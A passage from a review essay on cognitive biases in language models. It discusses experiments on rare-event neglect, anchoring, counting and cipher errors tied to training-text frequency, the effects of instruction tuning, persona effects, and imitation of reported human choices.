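| 6 or 0 | 8 or 0, paying in the same rounds as A | 91% | 59–96% |
| 6 or 0 | 9 or 0, paying when A does not | 65% | 50–61% |

In the first task, B loses 0.1 per round on average, but both people and models usually chose it. In the second, B gains 0.1 per round on average, and people and most models usually avoided it. Both groups acted as if they underweighted the rare payoff. They also did better in the third task, where B never pays less than A, than in the fourth, where B pays less half the time. Judged only by these totals, the models appear to share the human biases, with some differences in strength.

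The order of the choices, however, differed between the models and people. In the first task, the models abandoned B immediately after it lost 10, but had almost entirely gone back to it one round later. People reacted least to the loss three rounds after it happened, then became more cautious in later rounds. Earlier research had found the same response in people and attributed it to a search for patterns in the payoffs.

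Unlike any of the models, people also tended to switch after a surprise, even when the surprise gave them a reason not to. Among those who had just chosen A in the first task, 58% switched to B after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it gain 1. In the second task, those who had just chosen B and won 10 chose it again 33% of the time, compared with 52% after losing 1.

Horowitz and Plonsky compared the models' and people's choices with three simple rules. One of them, the recency rule, picks the option that paid more in the last round. It matched 78–91% of the models' choices, averaged over the tasks, and 67% of people's. The rule explains how the models arrive at the human bias, because it chooses an option that wins in 90% of rounds about 90% of the time, however large the rare loss. The models chose this way even when the prompt listed every previous payoff and they could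 have worked out the averages.

The recency rule doesn't fully explain the models' choices either. Another of the rules, win-stay lose-shift, repeats a choice only if it just brought a positive payoff. In the first task the two rules predict almost the same choices, so the data cannot distinguish them. In the second task their predictions differ, because option A always pays 0 and a player following win-stay lose-shift never chooses it twice in a row. That player would choose B about 53% of the time. GPT-4o mini in the chat format chose B 49% of the time, and win-stay lose-shift matched 92% of its choices, compared with 56% for recency. At least three processes may therefore produce the neglect of rare events in this one experiment.

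Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The sequences show that people and these models used different processes, but Horowitz and Plonsky did not establish which process people use. The recency rule matched 67% of human choices and a rule that picks the option with the best average so far matched 65%, but neither rule produces the wave.

### Putting people and models in the same equation

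*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) fits a single process model to the behaviour of both people and language models. The task has four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time, and the other three half the time. The player tries buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then says which button is the odd one out. The researchers collected 4,600 games from 46 people and at least 1,400 from each language model in each condition.

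The process model starts from the correct Bayesian posterior and distorts it. A memory parameter β controls the weight of old evidence. At β = 0 everything counts equally, positive values make the player forgetful, and negative values make early evidence dominate. A second parameter, κ, controls how decisively beliefs become a final answer. With perfect memory and no favourite button, the probability of naming button *k* is

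*p_k*^κ / Σ *p_j*^κ,

where *p_k* is the posterior for that button. If the posteriors are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, a player with κ = 1 names the first button 60% of the time, and a player with κ = 3 does so 96% of the time. Further parameters cover favourite buttons, the tendency to press the same one again, and attention to which buttons are available.

Guiomar and colleagues checked the method by simulating players with known parameters and trying to recover those parameters from the players' choices. This mostly worked, though β was hard to estimate for players who chose almost at random. The model also predicted new choices better than a baseline for all 38 players they fitted (individual language models in each condition, people as a group, and an ideal player).

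People and models that reasoned at length both succeeded in roughly 60% of games, compared with 67.8% for the ideal player, but their mistakes differed. The researchers calculated how often each player would have succeeded if it had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence it collected. By this measure, trying the wrong buttons lowered people's success rate by 1.5 percentage points, and drawing the wrong conclusion lowered it by 5.8. For the reasoning models, the averages were 5.1 and 2.9. Extended reasoning moved β closer to 0 and increased κ, but it improved the choice of buttons much less.

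The baseline used only how often each player made each choice, so beating it doesn't show that this process model is better than another. The equations also start from the correct posterior, so the fit can't show that any player computes one. A player who kept a rough tally of reds for each button might behave in much the same way.

Guiomar and colleagues also examined the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b during one example game in which the evidence first favoured button C and then button A. When the model reasoned extensively, its activity moved from a region associated with C to one associated with A, but when it reasoned little, the activity stayed near C, as the fitted parameters predicted. They describe this finding as correlational, and they did not alter the activity to see whether the model's choices changed.

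### Testing a theory of human choice

In Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, the process came from an existing theory in economics. According to the theory, people first classify a purchase as a pleasure or a practical matter, and this changes how much they care about quality and price. A shopper values a product at

*u* = α_Q × quality − α_P × price,

and an organic farm shop, say, raises α_Q relative to α_P. The researchers tested 12 models on choices between a standard and a premium product, with about 140,000 trials in all. Some prompts suggested pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, and others suggested an ordinary practical purchase.

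All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure, on average more than twice as often. The prompt could have this effect by changing the two weights, or by giving the premium product a fixed bonus and leaving the weights unchanged. Suppose the premium product is better by 10 points. Raising α_Q from 1.0 to 1.2 makes it more attractive by 2, and so does a bonus of 2. If the quality gap is 20 points, the change in weight adds 4 and the bonus still adds 2. Sun and colleagues varied the quality gap and the price of the premium product to tell the two explanations apart.

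The model became both more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type. In 12% both sensitivities changed in the wrong direction, and in the rest only one changed as predicted. A fixed bonus doesn't fit well either, because the prompts had less influence when the model already strongly preferred one of the products.

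Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from people's. That follows only if the theory is right about people, and they took its predictions from earlier research instead of giving people the same questions. They are more cautious about the similarities. The models seemed to classify purchases much as the theory says people do, but they acknowledge that other theories could predict the same behaviour.

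### When different procedures make the same choices

Every process model in this section faces what philosophers of science call underdetermination, meaning that more than one explanation fits the data. Collecting more data can't fully remove the problem, because a large enough table of prompts and answers could reproduce any finite set of choices. In practice, it is more useful to ask which further data would distinguish between the explanations that researchers take seriously.

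The order of choices is often the easiest data to obtain, since researchers usually have it already but average over it. In Horowitz and Plonsky's experiments, it was enough to distinguish people from language models. When the order of ordinary trials is uninformative, researchers can choose a more informative one, as Gupta and colleagues did by changing the coin's bias halfway through.

Confidence data distinguish between procedures that lead to the same answer. Samanta and colleagues could tell weak updating from excessive updating only because they read the probabilities. The same kind of data would help with anchoring. Suppose a model's answer would be 100 without an anchor and averages 125 after an anchor of 150. Its answers may all be near 125, or half may be 100 and half 150. The distribution has one peak in the first case and two in the second, and only the second looks like a choice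 between ignoring the anchor and copying it.

Interventions can distinguish procedures that predict the same results on all of these measures, as long as the procedures predict different effects of the intervention. For example, altering a model's internal representation of a source's reliability should change how strongly a number from that source anchors its answer if the model uses the number as evidence, but not if it only repeats recent numbers.

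Researchers cannot collect all these data for every model. Sun and colleagues had to leave GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their analysis of price and quality because the developers did not release the necessary probabilities. For such models, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers, which would be enough to tell whether their distribution has one peak or two.

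## Explaining a bias by how the model was trained

A process model describes how a language model reaches a biased answer, but not why the model came to work that way. The same distinction applies to back pain. Anatomy can explain how an upright spine strains the lower back, and evolutionary biology can add that the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs and that humans only recently began to walk on two. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that language models should have similar problems, because developers train them to predict text and people then use them for other things.

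Explaining a bias by the model's training supports different predictions from explaining it by the process that produces the model's answers. If a model anchors because it learned from text in which nearby numbers were informative, pretraining it on text in which they are less informative should reduce the anchoring, whatever process produces the estimates. Whether a warning in the prompt reduces the anchoring depends on that process, regardless of how the model acquired the bias.

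### Deriving errors from the training problem

This argument uses rational analysis, a method the psychologist John Anderson developed for studying human cognition. A researcher starts from the problem a system has to solve, works out what a good solution would look like, and predicts the system's behaviour from that. This places the analysis at Marr's computational level. Anderson described the problem by the system's goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, McCoy and colleagues take the goal to be next-word prediction and the environment to be internet text, with the computational limits coming from the design of the neural network.

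They then apply Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

Here the likelihood is how well a candidate output fits the input, and the prior is how common that output is in text generally. When a question has only one right answer, the prior should make no difference, because the likelihood of every wrong answer should be zero. But a neural network's likelihoods are rarely perfect. Some wrong answers get a likelihood slightly above zero, and the model can then choose one of them because it is more common than the right answer.

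Suppose a list contains 29 words, and a model's noisy estimate of its length fits 29 three times as well as 30. If 30 is ten times as common in text as 29, the odds are 10 to 3 in favour of 30, the wrong answer. If the list contains 30 words and the estimate fits 30 three times as well as 29, the odds are 30 to 1 in favour of 30. A model that answered in proportion to these odds would be right 23% of the time for the 29-word list and 97% of the time for the 30-word list.

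The argument implies that a model should be more accurate when the right answer is a common piece of text. The model should also be more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty, because its likelihoods will be noisier for tasks that appeared rarely in training. McCoy and colleagues expected the probability of the input to matter less, since neural networks usually perform well on new inputs that resemble their training inputs.

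### Counting and ciphers

McCoy and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 tasks with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Newer models have since replaced all five, but the experiments are still a clear example of predicting errors from how models were trained before testing for them.

Ku and colleagues cite this project's counting figures for GPT-4, which was 97% accurate when the answer was 30 and 17% accurate when it was 29. Each number was tested with 30 lists, so these percentages represent 29 and 5 correct answers. The example above gives similar figures, but it has two adjustable numbers, so it could match any two accuracies. The results across the whole range of list lengths are better evidence. When the models counted words, their accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten. For every model except Llama 3, accuracy was more closely related to how often a number appears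 in text than to how large it is. For GPT-4, the rank correlation was 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size, in absolute value.

A model that guessed 30 for every list of about that length would be right whenever the answer was 30, so GPT-4's high accuracy at 30 doesn't mean that it counted especially well there.

The cipher task was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence. It decoded only 13% correctly when the answer was a jumble of words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Its mistakes tended to make the text more likely. For example, when the correct answer was that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote that they "were changed".

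A shift of 13 is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, and is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded messages correctly at least half the time for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and less than 3% of the time for all the others. It incorrectly decoded one message with a shift of 10 as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The Bayesian argument predicts this kind of error, since a model with no useful likelihoods must rely on its prior.

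The probability of the input mattered little on most tasks, as McCoy and colleagues had expected. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, which a model can't work out and must have seen in training.

However, these experiments compared common and rare items without changing how any model was trained, and common items can differ from rare ones in other ways. With a shift of 13, for example, encoding and decoding are the same operation. Pig Latin, a play language, provided a closer comparison because its variants are equally simple. Speakers disagree about what to add to words that begin with a vowel, so "and" may become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". Most of the models encoded text better in the variants that were more common in public collections of internet text. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the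 probability of word sequences. Their results therefore suggest that the statistics of text are a cause, but not that next-word prediction specifically is.

### Later models

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the same group's tests repeated on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did much better on rare tasks than the models tested earlier. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. On the cipher task, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. A gap between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical sorting, hidden by high scores on the easier version of the task, also appeared when the task was made harder by using words that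 all began with the same letter.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models, including some from 2026, on counting identical items in a string, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas. Each model counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. A model with a limit well above 30 should therefore show no gap in accuracy between 29 and 30 items on this task.

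Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, as expected if the model relies on its prior when the likelihoods become uninformative. But Gemini 3.7 Flash's answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors, and in 31 of 62 errors when it had to write the number in words. The frequency of numbers in text doesn't obviously explain errors of exactly 100.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models on this test with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning. They suggest that when the items are identical, a chain of thought has nothing to attach a running total to. Reasoning may help more with other kinds of counting. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports higher average accuracy with reasoning in every group of its long-context counting tests.

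Even where the frequency of numbers predicts the errors, it doesn't explain where in the computation they arise. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen 2.5-32B's accuracy fell to 25% or less at several odd list lengths. A linear regression probe, which estimates the count from the model's internal activity, still gave the right number after rounding at least 75% of the time at every length. The model had information about the count but did not use it properly in its answer. A correct theory of why some numbers are easier than others might still not predict this.

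### Does anchoring save effort?

Resource-rational analysis treats the time and computation that thinking takes as part of the problem a system has to solve. Ku and colleagues describe it as a way to identify possible algorithms from a system's departures from the ideal solution. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues applied it to human anchoring. In their account, people start from the anchor and improve their estimate in small steps. Each step takes time and improves the estimate less than the last, so it is sensible to stop before the anchor's influence has disappeared.

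In a simplified version, an estimate starts at distance *d* from the right answer, each step leaves a fraction *r* of the remaining error, and each step costs *c*. After *n* steps, the total cost is

*d* × *r*ⁿ + *c* × *n*.

If *d* is 50, *r* is 0.8 and *c* is 2, it is best to stop after eight steps, which leaves an error of 8.4. If time matters more and *c* rises to 4, it is best to stop after five steps, which leaves an error of 16.4. People should therefore anchor more when time matters more, and less when mistakes matter more.

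The first premise is that the estimate starts at the anchor and moves away from it in steps. In a language model that answers directly, these steps would have to happen across its layers. The estimate could start near the anchor in the early layers and move away in later ones, but a final answer too close to the anchor does not show that this happened.

Explaining anchoring by early stopping also assumes that stopping early saves time or effort. A standard model that answers directly saves neither, because it passes each token through all its layers however easy the question is. The explanation further assumes that people, or whatever shaped their habits, weigh the time or effort of another step against the remaining error. Pretraining penalises bad predictions but not extra steps, since the number of layers is fixed. Early stopping is therefore a poor explanation of anchoring in a direct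 answer.

The account is more plausible for a model that writes a chain of thought, since it can vary how much it writes before answering. In all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. Using more tokens on harder problems doesn't show that it stopped at a sensible point, and the models in Dai and Fan's test often used many more tokens for no gain. A better test would vary the token limit and the stated penalty for a mistake in an anchoring task, and check whether successive estimates in the chain of thought move away from the anchor. It would support the account if the models made more adjustments, and anchored less, when the penalty was high.

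Another part of resource-rational analysis applies even to direct answers. A network's parameters can store only a limited amount, and training favours making the best use of that storage. A small model that can't store the length of every river may predict text best by relying on whatever number is nearby. This could help explain why Qwen3-8B anchored so much more than gpt-oss-120b in Jhang's experiment, though the two models also differ in their training. On this explanation, the model anchors because it lacks knowledge, so time pressure should make no difference.

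### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) changed part of the training themselves. They started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned their model on Tulu-2, instruction data made up of conversations, while T5's developers had used Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The tuned models differed in some of their biases. For example, on a test of belief bias with valid arguments, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

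Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset, a method they call cross-tuning. If biases come from the instruction data, the two models tuned on Flan should have similar biases, and if they come from the base model, the two versions of OLMo should. The researchers trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. They tested the resulting 12 models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.

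Changing only the random seed used in tuning could reverse a bias. The three versions of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias. The three versions of T5 tuned on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed between seeds. Bias scores averaged over the three seeds were more informative, and correlated with those of the developers' own tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. With a single tuned model, it is hard to separate the usual effect of the training data from chance.

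To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues wrote each model's 32 scores as a vector and asked which models were close together. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for each model is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the model's average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from those in the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no separation. The average was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. When they used scores for individual scenarios instead, the grouping by instruction data was also significant, but still weaker.

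Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. That is a fair conclusion about pretraining compared with instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart and models with different bases 1.33 apart, so the base model left plenty of variation unexplained.

The average scores for individual biases show what this looks like:

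| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first three biases depend mainly on the base model, but loss aversion varies with the instruction data. All six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored positive on it, while those tuned on Flan scored between −0.16 and 0.01. With 32 biases, one such split could arise by chance, but the general finding about pretraining may not hold for every bias.

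The effect attributed to pretraining may also reflect size or architecture, because OLMo and T5 differ in both as well as in the text they learned from, and the experiment can't separate these differences. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in six models that other developers had made by tuning Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B on one of two instruction datasets. These two base models are more alike in size and design than OLMo and T5, so architecture is less likely to explain the whole result.

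The main experiment used fairly light tuning. To save computation, the researchers trained a limited set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The developers' own version of T5, fully tuned on Flan, was much more biased on some tests. It scored 0.90 on in-group bias and 0.86 on status quo bias, while the lightly tuned versions averaged 0.19 on both. Heavier tuning might therefore have shown a greater influence of the instruction data. Results from the fully tuned Llama and Mistral models partly address this concern. But none of the models has more than 11 billion parameters, and all are several generations old.

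Itzhak and colleagues explain their results with a "latent bias" that a model acquires in pretraining and that later shapes its answers. When they designed the experiment, they assumed that this bias exists and that random seeds affect only how it is expressed. They did not measure it separately from the answers. Kahneman and Tversky could defend representativeness because they had measured similarity in a separate task. Without a comparable measurement, "latent bias" is a name for whatever stays the same when the instruction data changes.

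### Biases that appear after tuning

A year earlier, Itzhak and several colleagues had found that instruction tuning often makes biases stronger. The two findings are compatible. On the test of belief bias with valid arguments, both base models started near zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5, and moved in opposite directions when their developers tuned them. Neither model would have had much of this bias without tuning, but each would probably still have had a bias in its usual direction if it had been tuned on the other's instruction data. Which training stage caused the bias therefore depends on whether one compares the tuned model with its base model or with the same model tuned on different data.

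The low bias scores before tuning may also reflect the models' difficulty with multiple-choice questions. On a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that can barely answer such questions can't show much bias in them, so tuning may partly have revealed biases by making the models better at taking the test. In contrast, the more recent base models that Owusu and colleagues tested already showed anchoring.

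Tuning seems to create some biases. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random integer between 1 and *N* and calculated the probability of every possible answer. An unbiased model would give each integer a probability of 1/*N*. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models with usable answers, the tuned model was further from this than the base model. The most extreme was the tuned version of gemma-3-4b, a small Google model. When *N* was 30 and the start of the answer was already written for it, it gave almost all the probability to 17.

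Excluding the ends of the range, the base models gave multiples of ten between 0.92 and 1.12 times their fair share of the probability, while the tuned models gave them at most 0.12 times their fair share. Other biases were present before tuning. Base models chose the numbers 1 and *N* only 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the average number between them, and the tuned models almost never chose them. The comparison is imperfect because the base models needed two worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models did not.

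These results also limit what the frequency of numbers in text can explain. When models lose count, they often answer with a round number, but tuned models avoid round numbers when asked for a random one. The fact that 30 is more common than 29 can't explain both behaviours.

### Stereotypes during training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked stereotypes, which are associations between groups of people and characteristics, across more than 780 saved versions of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their tests compare the probabilities of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The findings may not apply to anchoring and framing, because those are effects of a change in the prompt on a model's judgment.

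In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% or so of pretraining, at about the time the model acquired basic language skills. It then changed little, even during instruction tuning. The model also tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words occurred together more often in a sample of the training text. That correlation was absent at the start and appeared within the first 2,000 training steps.

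One would expect pretraining to establish stereotypes, because predicting text requires a model to learn which words occur together. Anchoring can't come from word associations as directly, since a model may never have seen the anchor and the question together. Knowing when a bias appears in training also doesn't prove what caused it. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott notes that studying a process over time can show which changes reliably occur together and in what order, but does not think this solves the difficulties of explaining models.

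Yahia and colleagues could study more than timing because they had 25 models with the same design but different pretraining data. Most of the models showed a similar overall pattern of stereotypes, and the effects of particular changes to the data were hard to predict. For instance, leaving out text from Reddit raised the scores for racial stereotypes on one test and lowered them on another. Mixing two collections of text in one particular proportion produced more stereotyping than either collection did alone.

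Itzhak and colleagues could not afford to pretrain models from scratch, so their cross-tuning experiments did not compare models that were identical except for their pretraining text. To study anchoring this way, researchers could pretrain two such models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with the numbers near each quantity replaced by random ones. If informative numbers in the training text cause anchoring, the second model should anchor less.

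## Having a bias and imitating one

A hypothetical language model perfectly predicts what loss-averse people write. When offered a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5, 60% of these people write that they would refuse, although the toss gains 50 cents on average. The model therefore also refuses 60% of the time, which is correct as a prediction of the text but leaves open whether the model itself is loss averse.

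One reason to say the model isn't loss-averse is that it has nothing to lose. Another is that its answers depend on whose writing it is predicting. If it could also predict professional gamblers, it would accept a favourable coin toss as often as they do whenever the text seemed to come from one. But anyone who let the model place their bets would keep missing good ones, just as if they had hired a loss-averse person.

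Several things could be happening when a model refuses the toss. Its own processing may be distorted, so that a possible loss makes "accept" less likely by more than an equal gain makes it likelier, whoever is supposed to be speaking. It may be copying what it has read about people's choices, in its training text or in the prompt. Or the bias may belong to a character the model is playing, such as a cautious investor. These explanations predict different responses to changes in the question:

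| Change | Distorted processing | Copying | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt reports that most people do the opposite | Little effect | The bias reverses | Depends on whether the character follows the crowd |
| The bias becomes more expensive | Losses keep the same extra weight | No effect, if the model copies choices without regard to cost | Whatever such a person would do |
| The model plays someone else | Little effect | Little effect, unless the model has read how such people choose | The bias changes |

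Pretraining on the writing of loss-averse people could lead to any of the three.

### Biases that belong to a character

The idea that chatbots play characters comes partly from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). If a base model's prompt starts with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, the model will probably continue with what such an assistant would write next. On this view, a chatbot that names the wrong football world champions because its training data ended before the latest World Cup is playing a knowledgeable person from an earlier year.

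Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions claims to have thought of an object. If the player asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A similar check could work for biases. If a model starts with a range of possible characters and each answer narrows the range, its choices between bets should be more consistent within a conversation than across separate conversations. A fixed distortion wouldn't produce this difference, but a general habit of sticking to earlier answers would.

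Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. If so, every bias it shows belongs to a character it is playing. But they were writing mainly about base models, and they say the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down after further training.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to finished assistants. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of the evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". By the same reasoning, the Assistant might refuse good bets because the people it resembles refuse them. The paper leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

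Assigning a model a character changes its biases. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) reports how much risk aversion rose between a neutral version of a question and one meant to provoke it. Without a persona, the rise was 0.044 in GPT-4o and 0.544 in GPT-4o mini. Personas based on five personality traits increased the rise in GPT-4o, to between 0.166 and 0.338, but reduced it in GPT-4o mini, to between 0.353 and 0.436.

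A persona can have regular effects within one model that don't carry over to another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how training strengthens or weakens the effects of 57 personal attributes in small open models. In OLMo-3, the pattern they found on 181 questions helped predict answers to 45 new ones, but patterns from other models barely improved the predictions.

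A change of bias under a new persona does not prove that the original bias belonged to a character, because a persona is also an instruction. A prompt that describes the model as "comfortable disagreeing with others" is more or less an instruction not to conform.

### Copying what people chose

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) directly tested copying with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024, running 100 separate sessions for each model in each condition.

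In the first study, the models were told about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which were worth the same, although people preferred one of them. In half the sessions people preferred Tenits, choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, for example, and in the other half they preferred Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure payment of 10, 8 or 5 in one of the currencies.

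Suppose someone values a Tenit at *t* Tanas. The lottery is then worth 5*t* + 5 on average, and a sure amount of *s* Tenits is worth *st*. Ten Tenits are worth more than the lottery if *t* is above 1, and eight are worth more if *t* is above 1.67. Five Tenits are never worth more, because 5*t* is less than 5*t* + 5.

When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of the sessions followed people's preference, taking the sure amount in the popular currency but not in the other. When it was 5, 17.0% did. Copying therefore became less common when it cost more, but it continued even when no preference between the currencies could make the sure amount worth more on average.

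The second study reversed the quantities, so that people now preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This is no evidence of which currency they like, since anyone would rather have 12 of something than 11 of something equally valuable. The models still favoured the currency people had chosen, about as strongly as before. In every session, GPT-4o's written response treated the choices as showing a preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference illogical, but they encouraged it by introducing the examples with the statement that "people tend to treat them differently". A cooperative reader would assume that the examples illustrated this.

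The third study concerned loss aversion. The models read about a fictitious experiment with six coin tosses, each of which won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In one version most participants refused to risk $4, and in the other most accepted a risk of $6. The experiment had either 10,583 participants or 43. The models then decided whether to accept each toss themselves. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated the weight of losses relative to gains, λ, as

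λ = ½ × (6 / smallest loss refused + 6 / largest loss accepted).

A model that accepted a possible loss of $4 and refused $5 would score ½ × (6/5 + 6/4) = 1.35. These were the averages:

| Reported behaviour | Participants | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 10,583 | 1.257 | 1.742 |
| Loss averse | 43 | 1.218 | 1.742 |
| Gain seeking | 10,583 | 1.072 | 0.940 |
| Gain seeking | 43 | 1.072 | 0.929 |

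On this measure, a player who weighs gains and losses equally scores 1.10 if it refuses the even toss of $6 against $6 and 0.93 if it accepts, so neither model was clearly gain seeking. A model that copied the majority on every toss would score 1.75 in the loss-averse version, if it accepted the $3 risk on which people were evenly split, and 0.93 in the other version. Qwen's scores are almost exactly the same as these. GPT-4o copied the majority less closely.

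The number of participants made no significant difference, although it should matter to anyone using the report to learn about people in general. If 60% of 43 participants refuse a toss, the share of the population who would refuse it could easily be below half.

The effect of cost was less clear than in the first study. GPT-4o followed the report more when refusing cost 50 cents on average than when it cost nothing. But when Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o answer for all six tosses together, the report affected only its answer for the even toss, where copying was free.

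In the fourth study, the models read the abstract of a real meta-analysis of human loss aversion and then considered nine tosses. When the abstract put people's λ at 1.96, GPT-4o's λ was 1.785 and Qwen's was 1.170. When it put people's λ at 1.07, GPT-4o's was 1.043 and Qwen's was 1.047. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, its λ was 1.519 with the first and 1.082 with the second. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies.

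That goes further than the evidence. The models were told to answer using only the information provided, so they were arguably following instructions when they imitated the participants. When GPT-4o was shown no paper, its λ was 1.09, about the score of a neutral player who refuses the even toss. GPT-4o had almost certainly encountered many descriptions of loss aversion in training, so if reading about the bias were enough to cause it, GPT-4o should have been loss averse before it saw the abstract.

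### When the model has read the experiment

Training text contains the classic experiments, their results and decades of commentary. Researchers call this contamination because a model may base its answer on that text, giving either the answer participants typically gave or the one commentators call correct.

Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, found signs of the second kind. Their model never made the conjunction error on versions of the Linda problem with a different name, but it often did on new problems they wrote, so a test that used only the Linda problem would have missed the error. In the new problems, the model read a paragraph about someone's interest and judged whether the writer was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have both that occupation and that interest. It chose the combination, which cannot be the more likely answer, in 73% of trials,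 and in 96% when the question was about who had written the paragraph.

Mukherjee and Chang attribute the error to heuristics absorbed from human text. But an error that appears on new problems and disappears on famous ones could equally come from distorted processing, if the model has also memorised the correct answers to the famous problems.

Altering the test materials can also reveal when a model's seemingly human judgments are copied. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people with four models on 30 moral scenarios and reported that their ratings agreed well until the researchers changed a few words. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral.

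Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied both the materials and what the model knew about the test. Some prompts named the experiment, and others presented it as a routine task. Each task came in a textbook version and a version with invented content. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer before the participant replies. The results for gpt-oss-120b were:

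| Effect | People | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. When the model conformed, it stated the correct answer and then went along with the group. It seems to have been producing the result expected of such an experiment. The framing effect was larger with invented content, so the model wasn't just recalling the textbook percentages, though it may have learned the general pattern. This comparison used only one scenario of each kind.

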